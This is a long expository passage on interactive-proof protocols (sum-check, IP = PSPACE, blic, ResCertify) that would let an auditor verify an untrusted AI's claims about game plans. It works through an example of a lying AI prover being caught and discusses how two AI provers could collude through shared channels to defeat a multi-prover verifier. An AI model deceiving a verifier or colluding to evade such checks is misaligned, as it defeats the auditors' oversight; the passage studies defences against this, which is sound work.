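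After the last round, no operations remain, and the claim is about the polynomial for the rules with a number in place of every variable. The verifier can calculate its value herself, but only because the rules are written as a formula. A human judge who can assess real positions could not say who wins when Ann's move is 5, which is not a legal move.

An honest AI with a true claim always passes, because the correct polynomials satisfy every check. If the current claim is false, the correct polynomial would fail the check, so the AI has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points, because their difference is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d and has at most d roots. A random r therefore makes the next claim true with only a small probability, at most d/p. Otherwise the AI must defend another false claim, and this continues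 until the claim is about a value that the verifier can calculate herself.

This fact about roots is the one-variable case of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. In general, a non-zero polynomial in any number of variables, with total degree at most d, is zero at a random point with probability at most d/p. This is also why altering one entry in the four-entry table changed the polynomial's value at most points.

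The verifier keeps no secrets in this protocol. In the test for whether two graphs differ, she had to hide which graph she had started from, but here she sends only random numbers. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) defines a *public coin* proof as one in which the verifier draws every message uniformly at random from some set. The AI must still send Q before it learns r, because if it could predict r, it could choose a false polynomial that agreed with the true one at r.

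### Catching a lie modulo 13

Suppose p = 13 and the AI claims that Ann can force a win in the bit-picking game. The polynomial for the rules is x + y − 2xy. Applying "for all y" means multiplying its value at y = 0, which is x, by its value at y = 1, which is 1 − x. The product is x − x². This is 0 for both of Ann's possible moves, so the true value of the whole expression is 0, but the AI has claimed 1. Because x − x² is so short, the example can leave out degree reduction at first.

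In the first round, the AI should send the true polynomial, x − x², but the verifier would reject it at once because the check would give 0 instead of 1. The AI sends x instead, which is 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. The check succeeds because 0 + 1 − 0 × 1 = 1. The verifier then picks 5, where the AI's polynomial gives 5 and the true polynomial gives 6.

The AI now has to defend the claim that "for all y" gives 5 when x = 5. The true polynomial in y is 5 + y − 10y, which equals 5 + 4y modulo 13. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 9, and their product is 45, or 6 modulo 13. The product has to be 5, so the AI sends 5 − 4y instead. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, their product is 5, and this check succeeds too. The verifier then picks y = 3. The AI's polynomial gives 5 − 12 = −7, which is 6 modulo 13. The verifier puts x = 5 and y = 3 into the rules and gets 5 + 3 − 30 = −22, which is 4 modulo 13, so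 she rejects because the two values differ.

| Stage | The AI's version | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole expression | 1 | 0 |
| First polynomial | x | x − x² |
| Value at x = 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Second polynomial | 5 − 4y | 5 + 4y |
| Value at y = 3 | 6 | 4 |

The right-hand column also proves the opposite claim, that Ann cannot force a win. An honest AI proving this would start from the value 0 and send these polynomials, and it would pass whatever numbers the verifier picked.

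The liar could have escaped with better luck. The polynomials x and x − x² agree only at x = 0. If the verifier had picked 0 in the first round, the AI's next claim would have been true, and it could have answered honestly from then on. That has a probability of 1/13. Otherwise, suppose it continues as it did here, keeping the true value at y = 0 and adjusting the value at y = 1 until the product fits. Its second polynomial then agrees with the true one only at y = 0, which gives it another 1/13 chance. Altogether, it escapes with probability

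1/13 + 12/13 × 1/13 = 25/169,

or about 15 per cent.

A cleverer liar could do slightly better. The verifier has to allow a first polynomial of degree 2, because the true one has degree 2, and some false polynomials of that degree pass the check and match the true one at two points. Sending one of these raises the liar's chance of escape to 2/13 + 11/13 × 1/13 = 37/169, about 22 per cent, which is the most any strategy can achieve. The general error bound adds the largest possible chance of escape in each round, which gives 2/13 + 1/13 = 3/13, about 23 per cent.

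The bound is this high because 13 is a small prime. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 (about 2.3 × 10¹⁸), it falls to 3/(2⁶¹ − 1), or roughly 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The liar in the example would have about an 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ chance of succeeding.

The full protocol would add a degree reduction after "for all y". The correct first polynomial would then be 0, the reduced form of x − x². If the AI sent x and the verifier picked 5 as before, the AI would be falsely claiming that the reduced polynomial equals 5 at x = 5. The AI would next have to send the unreduced polynomial, and the verifier would check that −4 times its value at 0 plus 5 times its value at 1 equals 5. The correct polynomial, x − x², gives 0, so the AI would have to lie again, for instance by sending x a second time. The verifier would then pick a fresh number for x, and the protocol would move on to "for all y".

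### The error bound for a full game

Katz works out the total error for a formula with n variables and m clauses, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". The protocol has n rounds for the quantifiers, each with an error of at most 1/p. The n reductions closest to the rules come before any other reduction has lowered the degree, which may be as high as 3m, so each has an error of at most 3m/p. The other n(n − 1)/2 reductions deal with polynomials of degree at most 2 and have an error of at most 2/p each. Adding these together gives

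(3mn + n²)/p.

A game that needed 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses would take about half a million rounds. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the probability of accepting a false claim would be at most 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, about one in 74 billion. The auditor couldn't practically carry out half a million rounds by hand, so she relies on a program to do her part.

Such a program can be short. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, built a related protocol in about 400 lines of C++. They chose the same prime because its values fit into the 64-bit numbers that ordinary processors handle. Their bound has the same form as Katz's: the number of variables times the size of the formula, divided by the size of the field. On a set of competition formulas, it never exceeded 10^−8.9, or about one in 800 million. Running the verifier twice squares the bound, bringing it below one in 10¹⁷.

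These probabilities come only from the verifier's random numbers, and they apply to each attempt separately. An AI that could make a million false claims of the size above would have at most about a one in 74,000 chance of getting at least one accepted. If that is too high, the auditor can use a larger prime or repeat each proof.

### The resemblance to the Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for what it does. Many methods learn a function Q(a, s), which estimates the value of taking action a in situation s. (This Q is different from the polynomial Q in the protocol.) In a game without chance, the correct values satisfy the Bellman equation,

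Q(aₜ, sₜ) = r(aₜ, sₜ) + max Q(aₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁),

where r is the immediate reward and the maximum runs over the actions available next. Wäldchen's note replaces this by

Q(aₜ, sₜ) = OR of Q(aₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) over all aₜ₊₁,

with x OR y = x + y − xy. The reward term disappears because the only reward is 1 for a win at the end of the game. The note gives only the player's side. On the opponent's turn, the value is the minimum over the available moves, and the minimum becomes AND, which is multiplication.

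The result has the same form as the verifier's check for "there is", with the value before the move on one side and a combination of the values after each possible move on the other. This is the resemblance Wäldchen has in mind.

The replacement is exact only when every value is 0 or 1. For two moves valued at ½ each, the maximum is ½, but the OR formula gives ½ + ½ − ¼ = ¾. The error grows with the number of moves. For ten poor moves valued at 0.1 each, the formula gives about 0.65. The protocol therefore cannot directly use the estimated winning chances that game-playing networks commonly output.

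The two conditions are also tested at different points. Reinforcement learning tests the Bellman equation at positions that come up in play, so a program may satisfy it closely on average and still be badly wrong at a rare position, as with the altered table. The protocol tests its version at numbers like x = 5, which are not positions, and a false value at one position shows up at almost every such number. The degree reductions, which make up most of the rounds, have no counterpart in the Bellman equation.

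*Lecture Notes 22* sketches an alternative to OR that translates "there is" as an ordinary sum, so a formula is true exactly when the final value is not 0. This simplifies the check, but the values can be much larger than 1 and no longer show directly whether a position is won. The degrees still grow because "for all" is still translated as a product.

### Graded rewards and chance

Many plans aim at a score, a profit or a saving rather than a win. Wäldchen's note handles these by setting a threshold R and counting the game as won if the rewards add up to at least R. The formula has to keep a running total in binary and compare it with R at the end. The auditor then certifies that the player can guarantee a total of at least R.

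The auditor can also verify the highest total that the player can guarantee. Suppose all rewards are whole numbers and the AI says that the player can guarantee 700 but no more. The auditor asks for one proof that the game with a threshold of 700 has value 1, and another that the game with a threshold of 701 has value 0. The protocol handles both claims in the same way, as the honest proof about Ann and Bob showed.

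Chance makes this harder. Arithmetisation can easily describe a coin toss, since the value before the toss is the average of the values after it, (P(0) + P(1))/2, but this average is usually neither 0 nor 1. If a player chooses between two gambles that each win half the time, her true chance of winning is ½, but the OR formula again gives ¾, and the protocol would reliably certify that wrong number.

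The difficulty disappears when the AI has handed over a complete program and its only opponent is chance, because the player then has no choices left to make. The verifier can replace every coin toss with a sum and check that Q(0) + Q(1) equals the current value. This is the sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, which proves exactly how many of the possible results are wins. The prime p has to be larger than that count, or the proof gives only the remainder modulo p. The prime 2⁶¹ − 1 is large enough for 60 coin tosses. With such a proof, the verifier could detect a failure rate of one in a billion, which would take billions of simulated games to rule out by sampling.

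Values stored as rounded decimals need a more tolerant check. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, presents a version that proves a sum is approximately equal to a stated number. The verifier sets a tolerance for each round, and the larger the original claim's error is relative to that tolerance, the less likely she is to accept the claim. This covers sums, and therefore averages over random events, but taking the maximum over a player's moves is a different operation.

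Games in which choices and chance events alternate need a further encoding from complexity theory. The encoding starts from the polynomial-memory calculation mentioned earlier, which averages over chance events and takes the best or worst case over moves. Katz uses a similar calculation to show that interactive proofs can decide only problems in PSPACE. He treats the protocol as a game in which the prover chooses its messages and the verifier's messages are random, and computes the best chance any prover has of being accepted.

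Since the calculation needs only polynomial memory, a standard translation turns the claim "the winning probability is at least 90 per cent" into a quantified Boolean formula. The formula describes the computer's memory during the calculation. It expresses the claim that the computer gets from one memory state to another in a given number of steps as "there is a halfway state such that both halves of the calculation are correct", then splits each half in the same way. Every variable is again 0 or 1, so the protocol applies. But the "there is" and "for all" now range over memory states and halves of a calculation instead of moves, so the close resemblance to the Bellman equation disappears.

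The threshold device does not solve this problem, and in games with chance it can change the player's objective. Suppose one plan always earns 60 and another earns 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. The first has the higher average, 60 against 50. But with a threshold of 80, the first plan never wins and the second wins half the time, so a player who maximises her chance of winning will choose the second. An auditor who cares about the average would have to put the average into the claim.

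### Certifying a win and certifying a move

After the AI proves that a position is winning, the auditor still has to choose a move. She learns a little from the proof. When "there is" comes first, the values of the AI's opening polynomial at 0 and 1 show which settings of the first bit lead to a win. In the example, the AI sent x, which in effect claimed that Ann wins by picking 1. If the verifier accepts the proof, these values are correct, except with the same small probability, because the AI would have to defend a false opening polynomial in the same way as a false claim. But a move in a larger game takes several bits, and the verifier replaces the first with a random number before the protocol reaches the second, so the proof doesn't show her how to set the rest.

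A simpler way is to certify the position after each proposed move. The AI proposes a move, and the auditor works out the resulting position from the rules. She then asks for a proof that the player can still win from there, whatever the opponent does. If the proof succeeds, she makes the move, waits for the opponent's reply, and asks the AI for the next move. If it fails, she can ask for a different move, since she hasn't made this one yet.

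This way, the auditor can follow a winning strategy that nobody has written down. The AI only has to answer the moves the opponent actually makes. In the earlier game where the opponent names a product of two large primes, the AI would have to factor that one number rather than supply a short program that can factor any number. The auditor needs one proof for each of the player's moves, and the error probabilities add up. Ten proofs with the bound calculated above would have a total error probability of at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

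Each proof must also include the number of turns left. In a game where positions can recur, a player could move from one winning position to another forever without winning. Shaik and van de Pol avoid this by defining a winning position relative to a maximum number of moves. If the auditor reduces that number after every turn, a series of accepted moves must end in a win.

The protocol does not force the AI to keep helping. It could prove that nine moves were sound and then refuse to suggest a tenth. The auditor would know that her position was winning but might be unable to find the win herself, which could be as bad as losing if she had already taken irreversible steps. She could protect herself by asking in advance for a program that chooses all the moves, but some winning positions may have no program short enough to hand over.

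## How much work an honest AI must do to prove its plan

Even an AI that wants to help may fail to prove its plan, because it can be right about a position without having a proof. IP = PSPACE sets no limit on how long the honest prover may compute, and the prover in the standard protocol works through every setting of the variables. A strong chess engine instead follows promising moves for a while and then estimates, usually with a neural network, how good the resulting position is. Wäldchen expects certification to become easier as AIs reason better. Whether he is right depends on how much extra work an AI that already knows how to win must do to prove that its plan works.

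### Why winning can be cheaper than proving

Suppose the player's first choice is a single bit x, and the AI has found that x = 1 wins. That is all it needs to know to play the game. To start the proof, however, it has to send the straight line through the values of both choices. This polynomial is x if x = 0 loses and the constant 1 if x = 0 also wins, so the AI has to find out whether x = 0 wins even though it doesn't intend to play it.

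The problem grows with every round. Once the verifier has replaced the first two bits with random numbers r and s, the correct value is

(1 − r)(1 − s)V(0,0) + (1 − r)sV(0,1) + r(1 − s)V(1,0) + rsV(1,1),

where V(a,b) is the value of the position after choices a and b. The four weights are almost never zero, so the AI needs all four values, including those of positions that only a blunder would reach. In the earlier game of 20 turns, which takes 80 bits to describe, such a sum can have 2⁸⁰ terms, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A computer that added a billion terms a second would need 38 million years.

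A better protocol could reduce the honest prover's running time, but probably not to polynomial time. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that a polynomial-time honest prover for a coNP-complete problem would have consequences that most researchers consider false. Anyone could run the prover and verifier together on one computer and see whether the verifier accepted, which would solve every problem in NP and coNP in randomised polynomial time.

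Czerner and colleagues therefore compare the prover with an existing algorithm. They call a protocol *competitive* with an algorithm if the honest prover's running time exceeds the algorithm's by at most a polynomial factor. This standard suits programs that settle a question, even if they use shortcuts. It doesn't directly apply to a chess engine, which usually finds a good move without establishing who wins.

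### Proving the result of a full search

*Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, published in 2008 by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, gives a protocol for delegating a computation to an untrusted machine. It represents the computation as a circuit of S gates arranged in D layers. If the wiring is regular enough for a short program to describe, the honest prover's time is polynomial in S, and the verifier's time grows roughly as (D + n) times a power of log S, where n is the length of the input. Later versions reduced the prover's work to roughly a constant multiple of S.

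A game tree is a circuit of this kind. The final positions form the bottom layer, and each gate above computes a position's value from those of the positions one step later, using OR for the player's choices and AND for the opponent's. The protocol starts with a claim about the value at the top. At each layer, the sum-check protocol replaces the current claim with a claim about the next layer down at a random point, until the verifier can calculate the last value from the rules.

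With four bits per move, the 20-turn game gives 80 layers and requires a few thousand short rounds. The verifier's program could handle these easily, but the prover must evaluate more than 10²⁰ positions. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the number of rounds and raises the number of positions to about 10⁴⁰.

The AI can reduce its work in two ways. The first is to hand over a program that chooses the player's moves. This leaves only 10¹⁰ lines of play in the 20-turn game, and ordinary hardware can simulate them all if the program is fast.

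The other way to reduce the work is to merge lines of play that reach the same position. A Connect Four game has at most 42 moves, with up to seven choices each, so there are at most about 3 × 10³⁵ sequences of moves. But there are only about 4.5 trillion positions, so a circuit organised by position can be far smaller than the game tree, provided its wiring stays simple. Chess has around 10⁴⁴ positions by John Tromp's estimate, which is too many for merging to be enough.

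Anyone with enough compute to run an exhaustive search can therefore also use the protocol to prove the result. Reducing the work further requires exploiting the structure of the particular game.

### Decision diagrams

Couillard and colleagues showed that a common kind of solver, based on binary decision diagrams, can exploit such structure and still act as the honest prover. Each node of a diagram tests one variable and has two arrows, one to follow if the variable is 0 and one if it is 1. The arrows eventually lead to "true" or "false". All paths test the variables in the same order, and the diagram stores identical parts only once.

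Under the earlier rule, Ann wins if her bit x differs from Bob's bit y. The diagram's top node tests x. Its 0-arrow leads to a node that is true when y = 1, and its 1-arrow leads to a node that is true when y = 0. These three nodes save little over a table with four rows. But if the rule were that an odd number of 80 bits must be 1, the table would have 2⁸⁰ rows, while the diagram would have only 159 nodes plus the two endpoints. Each level after the first needs just two nodes, one for an odd number of 1s so far and one for an even number.

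A diagram also gives the polynomial that the protocol needs. If a node tests x, and its arrows lead to parts with polynomials u and v, the node's polynomial is

(1 − x)u + xv.

For Ann's rule this gives (1 − x)y + x(1 − y), which equals x + y − 2xy, the same polynomial as before. To evaluate it at x = 5 and y = 3, the prover starts at the bottom of the diagram. The lower nodes are 3 and −2, so the top node is −4 × 3 + 5 × (−2) = −22, or 4 modulo 13. The prover makes one pass through the diagram, however many rows the table would have had.

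The harder part is degree reduction. To solve a formula, the program repeatedly combines two diagrams with "and" or "or", and the prover must then reduce the degree of the combined polynomial one variable at a time.

Couillard and colleagues discovered that the solver already computes these polynomials as it combines the diagrams. Suppose it has to combine two nodes that both test x, with "and". It combines their two 0-parts, combines their two 1-parts, and joins the results under a new node for x. Before this step, the polynomial is a product P. Afterwards it is

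(1 − x)P(0) + xP(1),

which is exactly the degree reduction of P in x. If the solver works down the diagrams level by level, the half-finished diagram after each level represents the polynomial after one more reduction. The prover only has to keep these intermediate stages and evaluate them at the verifier's random numbers.

They built this into a program called blic and tested it on 172 false quantified formulas from a 2022 competition, allowing ten minutes for each. Blic solved 96, compared with 98 for CAQE, 91 for PGBDDQ and 87 for DepQBF. The version of CAQE they used produced no certificates. Acting as the prover took blic about 2.8 times as long as computing the diagrams. They left out another section of the competition, whose formulas have very many variables, because solvers based on decision diagrams perform poorly there without further optimisation.

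Another test of blic used a game in which players place dominoes on a line of squares. The table compares blic with PGBDDQ, which writes out a full proof. The figures are for true formulas, but false ones gave nearly the same results.

| Size of game | Solving and proving (s), blic | Data exchanged (MiB), blic | Checking (s), blic | Solving and proving (s), PGBDDQ | Written proof (MiB), PGBDDQ | Checking (s), PGBDDQ |
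|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 3.7 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 11.6 | 0.07 | 83 | 199 | 80 |
| 40 | 25 | 132 | 0.95 | 4,864 | 7,465 | 5,141 |

At size 40, the verifier needed about one second, while checking the written proof took almost an hour and a half. Part of the difference comes from the software, since PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python and store proofs as text. But the gap also grows with the size of the game, from a factor of 380 at size 10 to more than 5,000 at size 40.

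These results support Wäldchen's view for games whose decision diagrams stay small. Connect Four may be one of them, because Böck used decision diagrams to compute the table of all its positions. In principle, a prover could certify that computation in the same way. But the protocol works backwards from the answer, so the prover would have to store or recompute the intermediate diagrams.

Other games have no small diagrams. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that a decision diagram for the middle bit of a product of two numbers grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever order it tests the variables in. The rules of the earlier game, in which the opponent names a product of two large primes, include multiplication, so this prover would be of little use there, even though anyone can check a winning move with one multiplication.

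### Proving that a program always wins

Once the AI has supplied a program for the player's moves, it only has to prove that an ordinary logical formula has no solution. Industrial SAT solvers do this routinely, but mostly without decision diagrams. They write out a proof as they go, which can reach terabytes for hard formulas.

Czerner and colleagues took a first step towards such solvers with a protocol for the 1960 Davis–Putnam procedure. The procedure removes one variable at a time. To remove x, it combines every clause containing x with every clause containing "not x", adds the results and deletes the clauses it started from. The formula has no solution exactly when this produces the empty clause, a contradiction.

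For example, combining the clauses (x or y) and (not x or y) gives (y or y), which is just y. Combining y with a third clause, (not y), gives the empty clause, so the three clauses can't all be true.

The usual translation into polynomials doesn't work here, because different formulas can give the same polynomial at the numbers the verifier has chosen and yet need different results in the next step. The team instead translated x as 1 − x, "not x" as x³, "or" as multiplication and "and" as addition, with 0 standing for true. The cube keeps the two kinds of clauses apart. Before the procedure removes x, every formula has a polynomial of the form

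ax³ + bx + c,

in which a comes from the clauses with "not x", and b from those with x. Afterwards its polynomial is −ab + b + c. The verifier can therefore check a step that combines thousands of pairs of clauses with one multiplication and two additions.

Within 20 minutes, their program solved 79 of 108 formulas from families known to be difficult. On those 79, the interactive verifier needed roughly one ten-thousandth of the total time a standard checker took to check the written proofs. The prover was slower than the plain procedure by a nearly constant factor, but its memory use grew quadratically because it stored every intermediate formula. Czerner and colleagues say the protocol has no practical use for SAT solving yet, because modern solvers are several orders of magnitude faster than Davis–Putnam.

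### ResCertify and its two provers

ResCertify, a protocol from November 2026, drops the restriction to Davis–Putnam and can certify any resolution proof (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*). The verifier never receives the proof, and her work grows in proportion to the length of the formula plus the logarithm of the length of the proof.

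The provers encode the proof as three polynomials. One represents the list of clauses, and the other two record the two clauses each new clause was derived from. The verifier tests identities between these polynomials at random points to check that the list starts with the original formula, contains the empty clause, and derives every new clause from two earlier ones, which rules out circular arguments.

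At the end, the verifier needs the values of the three polynomials at particular points. In the protocol for games, she could calculate the final value from the rules, but here it depends on a proof she hasn't seen. A single prover could make up values that fitted its previous answers, so she asks a second prover, which doesn't know what she asked the first or how it answered. The second prover can't adapt its answers to that conversation, so it has to behave like a table fixed beforehand.

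Czerner and colleagues tested ResCertify on 2,890 formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses. All but 16 finished within an hour. On the larger ones, the verifier was about a thousand times faster than a program that read the whole proof. The prover took about 150 times as long as the solver took to find the proof, mainly because the prover had to evaluate the encoded proof many times. The formulas were small compared with those in solver competitions, and the prover's speed limited their size.

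The experiments also left out the protocol's check that the second prover's answers come from polynomials in which no variable has a power above 1. The team argues that a user can reasonably trust a solver on this point if its code is public. That is a sensible assumption about a SAT solver written by people, but an auditor who suspects the AI of deceiving her would have to run the check too.

### What two provers mean for an adversarial AI

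Czerner and colleagues warn that protocols with several provers can offer safety but not security. The verifier cannot confirm that two provers are independent, or that a prover has no memory of earlier questions. A faulty solver is unlikely to pass information between two machines in just the way needed to hide its mistake, but an AI that is trying to deceive the auditor might do so.

The error bound holds even if the provers agree on a plan before the questions begin, so they can be two copies of the same AI. But the bound no longer applies if one copy learns what the verifier asked the other, whether through a shared network, a common processor or a person who carries messages. The record of the exchange may not show that this happened.

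An auditor who uses ResCertify against an adversarial AI must therefore physically isolate the two copies and trust that they stay isolated. She would lose one of the main advantages of Wäldchen's proposal, which needs only one AI and works regardless of what that AI knows or remembers. Blic and the Davis–Putnam protocol keep this advantage because they use a single prover.

Cryptography is an alternative to isolation. A single prover can first send a short code that fixes its polynomials without revealing them, and later prove that its answers match the code. The guarantee covers only provers that can't break the cryptography, whereas the original protocol works even against provers with unlimited computing power.

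### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Estimates of the prover's cost often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted in October 2026. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both algorithms count the solutions of a formula with n variables and a fixed maximum clause length in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than n, so the hypothesis no longer supports the argument that proving "this program beats every opponent" must take fully exponential time. The refutation may even lead to a faster honest prover, because Anthropic's algorithm adds up products of entries from arbitrary tables, and a prover in the sum-check protocol computes sums of a similar form.

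The improvement is tiny, however. The new algorithms are consistent with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker conjecture from 1990 that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to n^0.99 or to any other fixed power of n below 1. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old lower bounds hold almost unchanged under this hypothesis.

These algorithms also save no time on any formula that someone could write down. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that Anthropic's method, as published, beats the best earlier algorithms on general 3-SAT formulas only above about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. His improvements reduce this to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹), and by his estimate no algorithm of the same type can gain anything below about 2^6000. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. OpenAI's method is of a different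 type, but below about 2^(10¹⁰) variables its main version is no better than trying every assignment. The auditor therefore gains nothing in practice from using these algorithms to check a program herself.

The algorithms deal with formulas in which all the variables play the same role, so they don't directly speed up deciding whether a position is winning, a harder problem in which "there is" and "for all" alternate. They don't affect IP = PSPACE, because its proof makes no assumption about how long 3-SAT takes. The argument against a polynomial-time honest prover still holds, because the new algorithms take far longer than polynomial time.

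### Language models as honest provers

In all these protocols, people worked out how to turn a solver into a prover. An AI that invents its own plan may have to do this itself. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models do this in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*. They built a benchmark of 100 cases, each with a true claim and a fixed verifier, and let the models write and run code. The problems are often intractable in general, but each case contains hidden structure that makes an efficient proof possible. The researchers confirmed that a strong model could finish within ten minutes if told about the structure.

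Forty of the cases require several rounds of questions and answers. Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved an average of 21 of these claims, and its GPT-5.6 Terra proved about 9. In one run analysed in detail, Sol failed 16 cases and Terra 31, although Sol had found the right method in eight of its failures and Terra in seven. Practical errors, such as mishandling the protocol or the available tools, occurred in 44 per cent of Sol's failed cases and 58 per cent of Terra's. Shu and colleagues also found that instructions about engineering or the specific problem substantially changed the success rates, so at least some of these failures come from a lack of practice with proving rather than from the difficulty of the claims.

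## Training a neural network to prove its plans to a fixed verifier

The language models that Shu and colleagues tested had to work out on the spot how to turn a solution into a proof. Wäldchen wants a network to learn this during training. The plan in *Arithmetic Reinforcement Learning and Certifiable Game Plans* has three steps:

1. Choose a simple game without chance and with a limited number of moves, such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four or Hex. Train a network to predict from the board whether the player can still win.
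2. Extend the network so that it takes the verifier's earlier random numbers as input and outputs the coefficients of the next polynomial.
3. See how well training can get the network to pass the verifier's consistency checks.

The first step is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second step goes beyond what game-playing networks do, because the network must give exact values for "positions" in which part of a move equals 5. Failed checks provide the training signal, much as violations of the Bellman equation do in ordinary reinforcement learning.

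The consistency checks by themselves are a weak training signal, however. In the earlier example modulo 13, the liar passed both checks and failed only when the verifier compared the last value with one it had computed from the rules. A network could also learn to pass the checks with wrong answers, so training has to include that last comparison. But a rejection at the end doesn't show which earlier answer was the first wrong one. In small games, the trainer can avoid this problem by computing the correct polynomials with a conventional solver and training the network on them directly.

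### What training can change

Soundness is a property of the verifier and holds against every prover, so it holds for the network before, during and after training. Training affects only completeness, which here means how often the network succeeds in proving a true claim. A computer can also check the proof of the soundness bound, as *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* shows for the sum-check protocol.

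Soundness also protects the training. Reinforcement learning often teaches a model to exploit flaws in how it is scored. If the network earns a reward only when the verifier accepts, a false claim about the earlier game with 1,000 variables has at most a 1 in 74 billion chance of earning one, unless the verifier's code has a bug.

Completeness is hard to achieve because one wrong answer ruins the proof. Tic-tac-toe has up to nine moves with nine squares to choose from, so it needs four bits per move, or 36 variables in total. Katz's version of the protocol then takes 702 rounds. If a network answers each round correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes about one proof in 1,160. At 99.9 per cent, it completes about half. For the game with 1,000 variables and half a million rounds, it would need an error rate of about one in 720,000 answers to have an even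 chance of completing a proof.

### Three designs for the network

Wäldchen sketches three designs and says that none of them fully satisfies him.

The first uses a ReLU network, a standard kind in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network receives numbers from the finite field for all variables but one, and outputs the coefficients of the polynomial in the remaining variable. Wäldchen expects this to be difficult to train, because the network would have to learn to multiply polynomials. He suggests adding some units that square their input. Squares give exact products, since

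xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

They don't solve the problem of taking remainders. The network calculates with real numbers, while a result modulo p jumps from p − 1 back to 0.

In the second design every unit squares its input, so the network is a polynomial and needs no approximation. But each layer doubles the degree, which brings back the problem that degree reduction was meant to solve. After 50 layers the degree can reach 2⁵⁰, and even with the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, a false polynomial might escape detection in each round with probability 1 in 2,048.

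Wäldchen hoped to get around this with tests for non-commutative polynomials, in which xy and yx count as different terms, because such tests can apparently handle exponential degrees and exponentially many terms. But he later added that the number of terms can grow doubly exponentially. With two variables and ten layers, for example, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ products of degree 1,024 if the order of the factors matters, and only 1,025 if it doesn't.

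The choice of field matters for this design too. *Expressivity of Shallow Neural Networks Over Finite Fields* (2026) shows that when a network's units raise their input to a fixed power, some coefficients of the resulting polynomial can be zero whatever the network's weights are. For example, in arithmetic modulo 2, (x + y)² equals x² + y² because the term 2xy vanishes, so squaring can never produce the product xy. Arithmetic modulo any odd prime avoids this particular problem.

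The third design replaces the neural network with a tensor network, which represents a huge table of numbers as a product of many small tables. Tensor networks can represent exponentially large polynomials while keeping their degree bounded, as the protocol requires. For example, the earlier rule that an odd number of 80 bits must be 1 can be written with one two-by-two matrix for each bit x, with 1 − x on the diagonal and x in the other two places. Multiplying the 80 matrices gives the value of the rule's polynomial in the top right corner, even when x is a number other than 0 or 1, such as 5.

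Wäldchen objects that this would go against the leading paradigm of deep neural networks. That suggests existing tools would help less, but it doesn't show that the design would fail. A more serious problem is that "for all" multiplies two polynomials. If one needs matrices of width 10 and the other of width 20, their product may need a width of 200. Tensor networks, like decision diagrams, would therefore work only for games whose structure keeps them small.

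### Near-misses and error correction

A game-playing network can be slightly wrong without harm. If it values a winning move at 0.97 instead of 1, it will probably still choose that move. A proof over a finite field, however, needs exact answers. If a network gets the coefficient of x wrong by 1, its polynomial's value at the verifier's random number r is wrong by r, which could be any element of the field. The network then has to defend a false claim, just as it would if the coefficient were wrong by a trillion. This also makes training harder, because gradient descent improves a network through many small adjustments that each reduce the error a little, but when the right answer is 6, an answer of 5 is no closer to being accepted than an answer of 12.

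Wäldchen asks whether the method could tolerate a system that sometimes makes mistakes. He notes that coefficients from a finite field allow some error correction, but doesn't say how. Coding theory has two standard techniques for this.

The first is to have the network supply more values than necessary. Three values determine a polynomial of degree 2. If the network gives nine, the decoding method for Reed–Solomon codes recovers the right polynomial even when three are wrong.

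The second recovers the value at one point from values at other points. Suppose the correct polynomial is linear in each of 36 variables. Along any straight line through the point, it has degree at most 36, so its values at 37 other points on the line determine it. If the line's direction is random, each of those points is a random point of the whole space. A network that is right at 999 of every 1,000 points therefore has at least a 96 per cent chance of getting all 37 right. Trying several lines and taking the most common result makes an error much less likely.

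Neither technique weakens soundness, because the network and the program that corrects it are together just another prover. Wäldchen also wonders about relaxing the consistency condition, but that would change the verifier, so someone would have to prove soundness again.

If a network were right at nearly all points of the field, one could use the random lines of the second technique to recover the value of every real position, where all the variables are 0 or 1. Learning the coefficients this well is therefore at least as hard as solving the game completely. If networks of polynomial size could learn them this well for all games of polynomial length, PSPACE would collapse to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, just as it would if every winning position had a short winning program. Training can therefore probably succeed only on games with helpful structure.

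### How well networks learn finite-field arithmetic

Wäldchen is optimistic partly because neural networks have become good at "grokking" abstract reasoning tasks. In machine learning, grokking means that a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples. Modular arithmetic is a standard test of it, but the numbers in these tests are small. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) used addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, with 30 per cent of the pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. Even modulo 113, the largest of these, there are only 12,769 pairs.

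A prime that small gives the verifier no guarantee. Katz's error bound is at least n²/p for a game with n variables, and n² is 1,296 even for tic-tac-toe, so with p = 113 the bound is greater than 1.

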